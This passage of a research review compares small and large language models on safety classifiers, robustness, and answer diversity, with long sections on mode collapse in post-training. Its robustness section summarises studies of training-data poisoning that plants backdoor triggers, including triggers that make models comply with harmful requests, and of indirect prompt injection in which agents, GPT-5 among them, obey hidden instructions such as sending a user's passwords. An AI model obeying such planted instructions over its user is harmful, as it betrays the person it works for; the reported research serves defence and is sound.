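| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |

Almost two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, so a program that blocked everything would score 64.7% and beat all four. The small LlamaGuard comes closer to blocking everything than the large one does. It fails to allow 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the large one. If both kinds of prompt counted equally, the small one would score about 61% and the large one about 60%.

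The case for the smaller version is stronger with ShieldGemma, where it caught 13 points more of the harmful prompts than the larger version and allowed nearly as many harmless ones. But the smaller version's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template Young used for the instructions, so the eight-point gap between the two sizes means little. Young didn't test the larger version with different templates. On 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, the larger version did slightly better, 29.7% to 27.6%.

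Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, conclude instead that size helps, calling scale a "multilingual safety buffer". They asked 15 models to judge whether conversations in ten African languages broke a set of rules. DeepSeek-3.1, with 671 billion parameters, did best when the rules were in the same language as the conversation, with an F1 score of 80.6 out of 100. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 76.5, compared with 69.7 for Llama with 8 billion.

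Their own results are less consistent than the phrase suggests. A specialised classifier based on gpt-oss scored 78.3 with 20 billion parameters but only 52.0 with 120 billion. The general-purpose model also scored lower at the larger size, with 64.6 against 75.4. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that safety training fitted the large classifier too closely to English, since it scored 95.1 in that language. That could explain why it did worse than the general model of the same size, but not why the larger general model did worse than the smaller one. Neither study establishes a rule about size, and in both the result depends heavily on the prompts and languages tested.

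### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also attack a model before anyone uses it, by publishing documents that end up in its training data. One would expect large models to resist this better, because they learn from far more text, which should dilute the effect of a few bad documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the larger models' extra clean text gave no visible protection.

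The larger models weren't easier to poison with a given number of documents, but the attacker needed to control a much smaller share of their training data, which makes the attack more practical than earlier research had assumed. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar attack, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also poisoned post-training data so that a trigger made models comply with harmful requests, and again the number of bad examples mattered more than their share. Developers can't count on size to protect a model from poisoning, though nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a flagship model with all of its post-training and data filtering.

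### Instructions hidden in an agent's inputs

Many models now work as agents, which read files, web pages and messages and act for a user. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can hide an instruction in it, for example to send the user's passwords to a stranger. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The user has done nothing wrong, so the agent should ignore the instruction and finish the user's task.

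A model has to be good at following instructions before anyone can hijack it with a prompt injection. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes tests from 2022 in which attacks succeeded 24% of the time against the largest GPT-3 and 8% of the time against the much smaller GPT-2. Today's small models follow instructions far better than GPT-2 did, so they have lost most of the accidental protection that came from following them poorly.

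*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models as agents on 40 command-line tasks, with 56 kinds of hidden attack. The table covers the runs without added defences, and each cell gives the smaller or cheaper model first.

| | Attack succeeded | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: nano, full | 8.4%, 26.3% | 63.3%, 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5: Flash-Lite, Flash | 17.6%, 23.2% | 60.5%, 46.1% |
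| Qwen2.5: 14B, 32B | 20.9%, 25.7% | 62.9%, 63.1% |
| Gemma 3: 12B, 27B | 18.7%, 13.8% | 47.1%, 60.2% |
| Llama 3: 3B, 8B | 29.9%, 22.0% | 13.8%, 36.1% |

The larger model was more vulnerable in three model families and less vulnerable in two. Claude isn't in the table because a spending limit cut short many of Sonnet's runs. GPT-5 often treated a hidden instruction as a legitimate part of the job and carried it out along with the user's request. Nano's lower task completion doesn't by itself explain why it was safer, since Llama 3B completed the fewest tasks and still obeyed hidden instructions in almost a third of its runs.

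GPT-5.4 resisted attacks better than GPT-5 without being less useful. Both models completed 92.5% of tasks when there was no attack, but attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 (12.6% of the time). A second scoring method, which looked for traces such as altered files, showed a smaller improvement, from 25.8% for GPT-5 to 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

Other tests give mixed results on size. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), attacks worked 4.2% of the time on small models and 1.2% on large ones, although some low rates came from models that failed to process the page at all. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that among models that sort search results, larger ones were usually easier to manipulate. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports attack success rates of 47.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 42.5% for a compressed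 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 27.1% for Llama 3.1 8B at similar accuracy on ordinary tasks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, concludes that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. GPT-5 was among the more robust models in that competition, although it did poorly in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. The software around a model may explain some of this disagreement. When Nguyen and colleagues retried previously successful attacks in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again.

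They also tried telling agents not to follow instructions found in files and tool outputs. On a selection of the most vulnerable tasks, this cut the attacks' average success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%, a much larger change than any between two model sizes in the table. Some models then completed fewer of the users' tasks. Gemma 3 12B's completion rate fell by 17 points, while GPT-4o-mini's rose by nearly nine.

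### Which kinds of robustness come with size

Increasing a model's size most reliably improves robustness when a changed input keeps its meaning, as with reworded questions and unusual token splits. Handling these inputs requires a better grasp of language, which developers already pursue because it raises capability scores. Progress here is therefore weak evidence that a developer takes robustness seriously.

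Hidden instructions and poisoned documents are a different problem, because a more capable model can already read them. The model has to learn which text to trust, and predicting the next token doesn't teach that. Developers have to add protection through data filtering, training against attacks and limits on what an agent may do. Dialects with little text online also need separate attention, probably more data, though Held and colleagues haven't tested whether that would close the gap. Neglect would do the most damage in these areas, and critics have the best chance of finding it there.

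## Do larger models give less varied answers?

Critics have clearer examples of small models beating large ones on output diversity than on refusals or robustness. On Zhang and colleagues' NoveltyBench test, the smallest Gemma 2 model gives almost twice as many different answers as the largest. But larger models sometimes score higher when the measure of variety also counts the quality of the answers.

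### Ten answers to the same question

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, which ask for a random choice, one of many correct answers to a factual question, a piece of creative writing or an opinion. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times.

When the researchers asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five of the answers they printed, while eight members of the research team named eight different cars. When asked to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13.

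The first score, distinct-*k*, is the number of different answers in *k* tries. To count them, the trained classifier compares each answer with one from every existing group, and starts a new group if it finds no match. The second score, utility, weights each new answer by its quality and by how likely the user is to see it.

The number of distinct answers and the utility score can rank two models differently. Suppose each model answers three times. NoveltyBench uses a patience of 0.8, which gives the three answers weights of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. A small model gives three different riddles, each of quality 5. A large model gives a riddle of quality 8, repeats it, then gives a new one of quality 8. The small model has more distinct answers, 3 to 2, but its utility is lower. It scores 5 × (0.41 + 0.33 + 0.26) = 5.0, while the large model scores 8 × (0.41 + 0.26) = 5.4 because the repeat adds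 nothing. If the large model had given the same riddle all three times, its utility would have been 3.3.

The table gives the main results. Each family's models are ordered by size, or by how the developer positions them if it doesn't publish sizes.

| Model family | Different answers in ten | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 5.66, 3.25, 3.03 | 4.63, 3.93, 3.77 |
| Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | 6.74, 5.10, 5.24, 2.49, 3.20 | 2.81, 3.24, 3.76, 2.87, 3.39 |
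| Command R: 7B, R, R+ | 3.58, 2.68, 2.79 | 3.35, 2.98, 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.0: Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 2.83, 2.81, 2.25 | 3.20, 3.17, 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5: Haiku, Sonnet | 1.94, 1.76 | 2.50, 2.36 |
| GPT-4o: mini, full | 2.65, 2.88 | 3.11, 3.27 |

In five of the six families, the smallest model gave a larger number of different answers than the largest. The exception is GPT-4o, which scored higher than its mini version on both measures. The gap is only about a quarter of an answer.

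The rise in Llama's count from 70 to 405 billion parameters compares two different versions, so it isn't clearly a second exception. The 70B model comes from Llama 3.3, which Meta released five months after Llama 3.1. Within Llama 3.1, the count falls from 5.24 at 8B to 3.20 at 405B, which fits the overall finding that larger models give less varied answers. The very low count at 70B is probably due partly to Llama 3.3's training as well as to the model's size.

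Gemma models give fewer distinct answers as they get larger, but the number falls by 2.4 between 2B and 9B and by only 0.2 between 9B and 27B. Someone choosing between a flagship and a slightly cheaper model would usually notice little difference in variety, because both repeat answers a lot.

The 1B Llama gives the largest number of different answers of any model, but its utility is lower than the 8B Llama's because much of that variety is of little use. The utility formula implies that its new answers had an average quality between about 3 and 5 out of 10, with earlier answers counting for more, while the 70B model's averaged at least 6. Some smaller models still score higher than larger ones when quality is counted. The 2B Gemma has the highest utility of all 20 models, and the 8B Llama beats the 405B one on both measures, the number of different answers and utility.

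Utility also depends on the user's patience, meaning how many answers they want. When patience is zero, only the first answer counts, and the larger Gemma and Llama models do better. As patience rises, the larger models' utility falls faster than the smaller models' does. Most benchmarks score a single answer, so they would show only the larger models' advantage.

### How far to trust the pattern

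The classifier's agreement with people is 79% in the paper's main text but 71% in an appendix. If its mistakes are equally common for every model, they probably make the models look more alike than they are. Wrongly matching two different answers lowers the count most for varied models, which have more groups to match, while missing a repeat raises it most for repetitive models. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 5.66 and 3.03, but they make the gap between 2.65 and 2.88 hard to interpret.

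Later results partly confirm the pattern. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) lists NoveltyBench utilities of 2.94 for Claude 3 Haiku and 2.67 for the larger Claude 3 Opus. It also lists 2.26 for Gemma 3 27B, well below the 3.77 of its same-sized predecessor, so a new version can change the score as much as a new size can. The much larger Qwen3-235B, however, scores 3.89, higher than all but two of the 20 original models.

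Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found the same trend with a different method. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of four sizes each write stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers measured how widely the labels varied. Among post-trained models, the larger ones wrote less varied stories, but among base models the larger ones wrote more varied stories, so size alone doesn't reduce variety.

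Asking a model for several different answers increases variety to some extent. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time. Each model's answers were then roughly as varied as those of eight people. Rewording the prompt or telling the model to be original made little difference. Springer and colleagues also got more variety by asking for several stories at once. With this method, larger Qwen models still gave less varied stories than smaller ones, but size no longer mattered much for Llama models.

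Small models can also give answers that vary little. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), a small post-trained model gave nearly the same answer at least 95% of the time on 73 of 120 open-ended prompts. When its answers varied, they were worse.

### When quality counts

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety matters little unless the answers are good. They began with computer programs because a computer can check both variety and quality without human judgment. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that describe a program's input but not what the program should do with it, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs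 on every test. The score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

For example, if 20 of a model's 32 programs run and those 20 do 12 different things, the model scores 12/32, or 38%. If all 32 programs are different but only five run, it scores at most 5/32, or 16%.

Larger models scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on this measure of program variety (p = 0.017). Among models with post-training, the difference was about the same size but not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the evidence that larger post-trained models write more varied programs is weak.

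The result was clearer for stories. Shypula and colleagues used 100 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate each story's quality and how similar pairs of stories were. Larger models' stories were slightly more alike, by a fifth of a standard deviation. When the measure of variety also counted quality, larger models scored about half a standard deviation higher than smaller ones. Two pairs of models from the study, all given the same simple prompt, illustrate this. Tülu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 with different post-training.

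| 8B and 70B versions | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, counting quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 37.3, 69.4 | 47.9, 29.1 | 6.0, 11.3 |
| Tülu 3 | 90.7, 92.0 | 24.8, 21.2 | 19.0, 16.0 |

The small Llama's stories differed much more from one another, but the judge rated them poorly, so the large Llama scored almost twice as high once quality counted. With Tülu, the 8B model wrote nearly as well as the 70B model and scored higher on both measures of variety. The two Tülu models were almost level when the prompt included worked examples, and the 70B model led slightly when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

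The formula also penalises poor writing heavily. For each pair of stories, it multiplies their difference by the quality of the first and again by the quality of the second. Applying this to the average scores gives

8B: 0.479 × 0.373 × 0.373 ≈ 0.067
70B: 0.291 × 0.694 × 0.694 ≈ 0.140

which is close to the published scores of 6.0% and 11.3%. Multiplying by quality only once would give 0.179 and 0.202, a much narrower lead for the large model. Both formulas are reasonable, but neither tells us how much a reader would give up in quality for a more surprising story.

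Small models have another advantage if the user can ask many times. Shypula and colleagues divided each model's score on the programming tasks by its number of parameters, and found that models with around 500 million parameters were often the most efficient. A researcher who needs thousands of different programs may do better by running a small model many times and discarding the failures. However, the comparison used only 32 programs per task, and a small model might start repeating programs sooner than a large one. This efficiency also matters little to someone who wants one good story.

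### The variety of facts

People also ask chatbots about history, politics and public figures, and if the answers vary little, everyone may learn the same few points. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much the answers of 27 models vary. They applied 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, to each of 155 topics and broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims. They then used a program to group claims that implied each other.

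The score is the effective number of claims, an idea that ecologists use to count species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, D is about 2.6, because a reader will rarely meet the other three. To compare models fairly, Wright and colleagues also cut each sample down until it captured the same estimated share of what the model could produce.

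The baseline estimate for medium-sized models was 910 effective claims per topic. Models with up to 8 billion parameters had about 219 more, and those with at least 27 billion had about 186 fewer, so the large models had roughly 36% fewer than the small ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same points more often, but they didn't test this.

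Other choices made a bigger difference than size. Supplying search results added about 657 claims, while the gap between large and small models was about 405. Newer models were also more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, at 2,621, more than five times GPT-4o's. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, so this score isn't evidence about the effect of size, but it shows that a highly capable model can offer a wide range of claims. The top 40 Google results for a topic scored higher still, at 3,110.

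So the variety of claims has generally been rising over time, even though large models offer less of it than small ones.

Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so a model that made up a new date of birth in every answer would be rated as more varied. A small model's extra claims may include more mistakes, and without a count of the true ones we can't tell how much useful information larger models leave out.

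### Fifty answers from each model

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the variety and quality of answers from 18 open models. They asked each model to list as many answers as it could, and repeated the request until they had 50. Their main score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the maximum possible total for 50 answers. If 30 of the 50 are distinct and each has a quality of 4 out of 10, coverage is 120/500, or 24%. The order of the answers doesn't affect the score.

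The results below are for 200 of NoveltyBench's prompts from real conversations.

| Model family | Different answers in 50 | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2: 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 42.6, 33.8, 29.4, 30.4 | 3.0, 3.7, 4.2, 4.3 | 23.8%, 22.3%, 21.8%, 23.2% |
| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 31.5, 31.9, 33.9, 29.2 | 3.3, 3.5, 3.9, 4.3 | 18.7%, 19.6%, 23.4%, 22.2% |
| Llama 3: 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 20.8, 17.7, 18.9, 16.4 | 2.4, 3.3, 3.4, 4.2 | 9.7%, 10.2%, 11.5%, 12.0% |
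| Qwen3: 0.6B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 31.4, 25.0, 26.0, 29.7 | 3.0, 4.2, 4.0, 4.1 | 16.7%, 17.5%, 17.2%, 20.4% |

In all four families, the largest model gave fewer different answers than the smallest, but better ones. In Olmo these two effects nearly cancel, so the 1B model, with more varied answers, and the 32B model, with better ones, reach almost the same coverage. In Llama the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety, and coverage rises with every increase in size. Gemma's coverage is highest at 12B.

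Liu and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models offer the best balance, based on the prompts that NoveltyBench's researchers wrote themselves. The 8B Llama and the 14B Qwen did best on those prompts. But a medium-sized model did not come first on the real conversations, where the 1B Olmo had the highest coverage of all 18 models.

Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had coverage between 18.8% and 21.5%. They wrote better answers than most of the open models but repeated themselves more. Google's cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave more different answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro (27.5 against 23.7) at the same average quality, which is rare for a smaller model. GPT-5.4 outscored the older GPT-4o mini because its answers were better, although it gave about one fewer different answer.

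The best model also changes from prompt to prompt, and a user gains far more from matching the model to the prompt than from following any rule about size. Using the 1B Olmo for every prompt gives a coverage of 23.8%, while choosing the best of the 18 models for each prompt gives 33.0%.

### How the definition decides the answer

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. A larger model usually gives fewer different answers, but more of them are good. Whether it is more varied than a smaller one therefore depends on how good an answer has to be to be counted.

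Liu and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation. The 1B Olmo gave 42.6 different answers with a mean quality of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.8. The 32B model gave 30.4, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only approximately true, the number of different answers above a given quality would be:

| Minimum quality | Olmo 2 1B | Olmo 2 32B |
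|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 24 |
| 3 | 19 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |

The small model suits someone who wants raw ideas and is happy to discard most of them, while the large one suits someone who wants several riddles worth telling. Neither choice is more correct, so any claim that large models are more or less varied needs to specify what the variety is for.

The result also depends on how a study measures the difference between answers. Many studies turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the lists are. When Wright and colleagues did this with their own data, the effect of model size disappeared. They point out that a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one denying it have embeddings with a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) used embeddings on 15 models and found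 an average similarity of about 0.8 between one model's answers to the same prompt. It leaves open whether distance between embeddings matches the creativity that people value.

The second choice is how to ask. Zhang and colleagues drew single answers independently, Liu and colleagues asked for lists, and Wright and colleagues varied the wording. When Liu and colleagues switched from lists to single answers, using the model that had been best for each prompt worked less well than using one good model for every prompt. The way of asking may explain why results for Gemma 3 differ so much between studies. Gemma 3 27B did much worse than Gemma 2 27B on NoveltyBench, but Wright and colleagues found that Gemma 3 made one of the largest gains of any new generation.

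By nearly all of these definitions, when a larger chatbot scores higher on variety, it is because its answers are better, and seldom because it draws on a wider range of them. GPT-4o's small lead over its mini version is the main exception. Increasing a model's size therefore improves variety much less reliably than it improves capability. Between the 1B and 32B versions of Olmo 2, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 41% to 73%, while diversity coverage, which gives the larger model full credit for its better answers, went from 23.8% to 23.2%.

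Models of every size also fall short of outside standards for variety, such as human answers, web searches and training text. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave less varied answers than eight colleagues at one university unless the researchers asked for something different each time. All 27 models in Wright and colleagues' study offered a narrower range of claims than a web search. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model continued text with 12% to 33% less variety than its training text, depending on the method for picking each token. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also produced substantially less variety than their training text. Developers couldn't get more varied answers just by choosing a different model size.

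## Is variety lost through neglect, or through the training that makes models helpful and safe?

Post-training is a likely cause of repetitive answers, since larger models write less varied stories than smaller ones only after post-training. If making a model helpful and safe also narrows what it writes, developers may be losing variety because they focus on other attributes. This would still be neglect if they could easily restore the variety and haven't.

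### What the reward formula predicts

Preference training gives each answer *y* a reward *r(y)* based on ratings. A model trained on the reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

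where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, so the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

For any two answers, the new odds are therefore the old odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β).

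Suppose the reference model produces riddle A nine times as often as riddle B, and raters like both equally. The reward gap is zero, so preference training leaves the original nine-to-one odds unchanged, whatever the value of β.

Suppose the reference model tells both riddles equally often, but A earns 0.1 more reward and β is 0.02. The odds of A over B become exp(5), or about 148 to 1. Someone who asked for a riddle ten times would have about a 1 in 15 chance of seeing B at least once. With a β of 0.2, the odds would be 1.6 to 1.

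Researchers call this concentration on a few answers mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a result of the training objective rather than a malfunction. When the penalty is weak, or when good answers earn equal rewards and the reference model already favours one, the optimal model under that objective concentrates on a few answers, so a better training algorithm only brings the model closer to that optimum.

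Raters can make the imbalance worse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that raters favour answers a base model is likely to produce, even among equally correct ones. In the first example, if riddle A gets just 0.044 more reward for being familiar, its odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1.

Papers disagree about which part of the formula reduces variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves every answer with some probability if the reference model did, and concludes that it prevents collapse. But the proof holds even when one answer is favoured 148 to 1, which is little help to someone who wants a new riddle. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward,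 which the penalty only counteracts.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the way training proceeds. In its simplified model, which has no penalty, all correct answers earn the same reward, but the one that starts out most likely eventually gets all the probability. The language model gives that answer most often, so training reinforces it most often.

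### 105 models name a tree

The largest recent survey of sameness uses very short answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one word, and repeated each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 20 categories that psychologists had also tried on people, the top answer took 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of people's first answers. (The people were American undergraduates around 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could, so the comparison is rough.)

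Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match it)

with a small correction so that a completely new answer doesn't score infinity. An answer that half of the other models' replies match scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth of them match scores 3 bits. A model's score is the average over all its answers.

Surprisal measures how unusual a model's answers are, which is different from how varied they are. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese eight times out of eight, which is unusual but not varied. Across the panel, though, models whose own answers varied more also tended to have higher surprisal (correlation 0.85).

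The most unusual answers came from models that Parikh describes as lightly post-trained or tuned to play characters. Phi-4 scored highest, at 5.30 bits, and the six character-tuned models averaged 2.50. Leading American developers' models averaged 1.54, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.00. Small models didn't cause the overall sameness. In an average category, the most common answer made up 64% of the answers from the 87 models by major developers and 56% from the other 18, most of which are small or character-tuned. Leaving out the major developers' own small models changed almost nothing.

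Parikh couldn't measure how much post-training each model had received, and the heavily trained models tend to be larger and newer. Seven of the 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave weren't valid examples of the category. Other unusual answers depended on random sampling. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely word, the character-tuned WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of all.

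DeepSeek allows a cleaner comparison because several of its models share a base model. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits. V3.2, which had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, scored 3.23, the third highest in the census. Extensive post-training therefore doesn't have to make a model conventional. Claude models became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, but some later ones became less conventional again, including Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98.

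### Which stage narrows the answers

Early research suggested that preference training reduces variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. After preference training, it wrote better summaries than the model with only supervised fine-tuning, even of news articles, which it hadn't been trained on. But its summaries of the same post varied much less on two of three measures. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions, perhaps because their measures work best on short answers.

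Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty, which according to the formula should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. Quality fell, as they expected, but variety fell too, so real training doesn't always follow the formula. They compared preference training only with supervised fine-tuning, so their main result couldn't show how much variety that earlier stage had already removed.

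In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could measure that because the Allen Institute publishes its Olmo 3 models after each training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

| Olmo 3 7B version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
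|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million answers by just two other models. Instruct started from Think's first training stage, then trained on answers from a wider range of sources and regained some variety. Preference training then removed most of what it had regained, and the two versions ended up almost equally repetitive. Turning off Think's reasoning made its answers less accurate but no more varied.

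RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no penalty for drifting from that model, and kept an average of 93% of its variety. This may still be consistent with the prediction that one correct answer eventually takes over, because the average includes many tasks that the rewards didn't cover and training may have stopped long before that happened. The results on school mathematics fit the prediction better, since Instruct lost 37% of the base model's variety there through the same kind of training.

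In Parikh's one-word test, too, most of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning. For Olmo 3.1 32B, surprisal fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 at that stage, and then only to 2.15 by the end of training. The spread of the model's own answers shrank from the equivalent of about nine equally likely words to between two and three. Supervised fine-tuning also had the largest effect in Tülu 3 8B, and the later stages slightly reversed it. Part of the drop is harmless, because a base model that hasn't learned to answer questions produces many stray words.

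### Did the base model already have a favourite?

Supervised fine-tuning may only bring out preferences that a model formed in pre-training. To test this, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 examples and asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. In one version, they added one example per topic that compared the topic to food, such as time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the food metaphors and still called time a river in 48% of its answers. When the added example used the metaphor the model already favoured, that metaphor's share rose to between 48% and 92%.

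Fortier and colleagues also produced this sameness without fine-tuning. Given a plain prompt, the base model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, as a chatbot might, it compared time to a river in 87% of cases. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences but rarely introduces them, so more varied training examples might not help much.

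Parikh found something similar by comparing probabilities instead of answers. Among about six leading candidates per category, the base models already ranked the census's top answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning did not change that share but gave the top answers more of the probability.

Skobelev and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about data after measuring how often two answers to the same question match, in models and in people. Before training on survey responses, three of their four small models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough real responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and became less varied.

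These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One odd metaphor among a thousand examples can't shift a strong preference, but Fortier and colleagues found that five to seven copies could. Skobelev and colleagues used many people's answers to the same kind of question, which gives a model much stronger evidence to learn from. Fine-tuning moves a model toward the variety in its examples, and answers written by two other chatbots don't contain much. But human examples may not be enough on their own. Skobelev and colleagues note that the effects of preference training persist however much preference data developers collect.

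### A cost of better answers

The evidence supports the view that models lose some variety through the training that makes them helpful, rather than through neglect. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety in creative writing, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety, and the judge preferred its stories about half the time. It got only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems right, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A developer who skipped the training stages that narrow answers would have a much worse chatbot.

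Some of the lost variety was also worthless, because it consisted of wrong answers. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. On one programming test, over 90% of the lost variety came from eliminating wrong programs. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, so users lost real alternatives. The mathematics tests fell in between, at 57–64%.

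The evidence is much weaker for safety training. None of these studies trained the same model with and without safety examples, so they can't show whether learning to refuse dangerous requests makes riddles more alike. There is no obvious reason it should, since a model can refuse to explain how to make a toxic gas and still know ten riddles. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) says researchers have done too little work on making AI safe without making its answers uniform.

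When training both improves a model's answers and narrows their range, the narrowing may not be necessary for the improvement. Kirk and colleagues suspected that some trade-off was unavoidable but that the methods of 2023 gave up more variety than necessary. Newer remedies test that suspicion.

### What users can recover by asking

Users can get some variety back without any training. Asking for a different answer each time works well, as the NoveltyBench results showed, but the user has to know that the first answer was a stock one.

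Asking for something unusual works less well. In an earlier, 44-model version of the census, Parikh changed "Name a fruit" to "Name an unusual fruit". The number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but the answers still clustered, with durian making up 44% of them and the top three fruits 84%.

Raising the temperature is just as easy, but it adds more incoherence than novelty, according to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) also finds that existing rules for choosing tokens often fail to recover meaningful variety. Karouzos and colleagues likewise conclude that developers have to address the problem during training.

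### What developers could change in training

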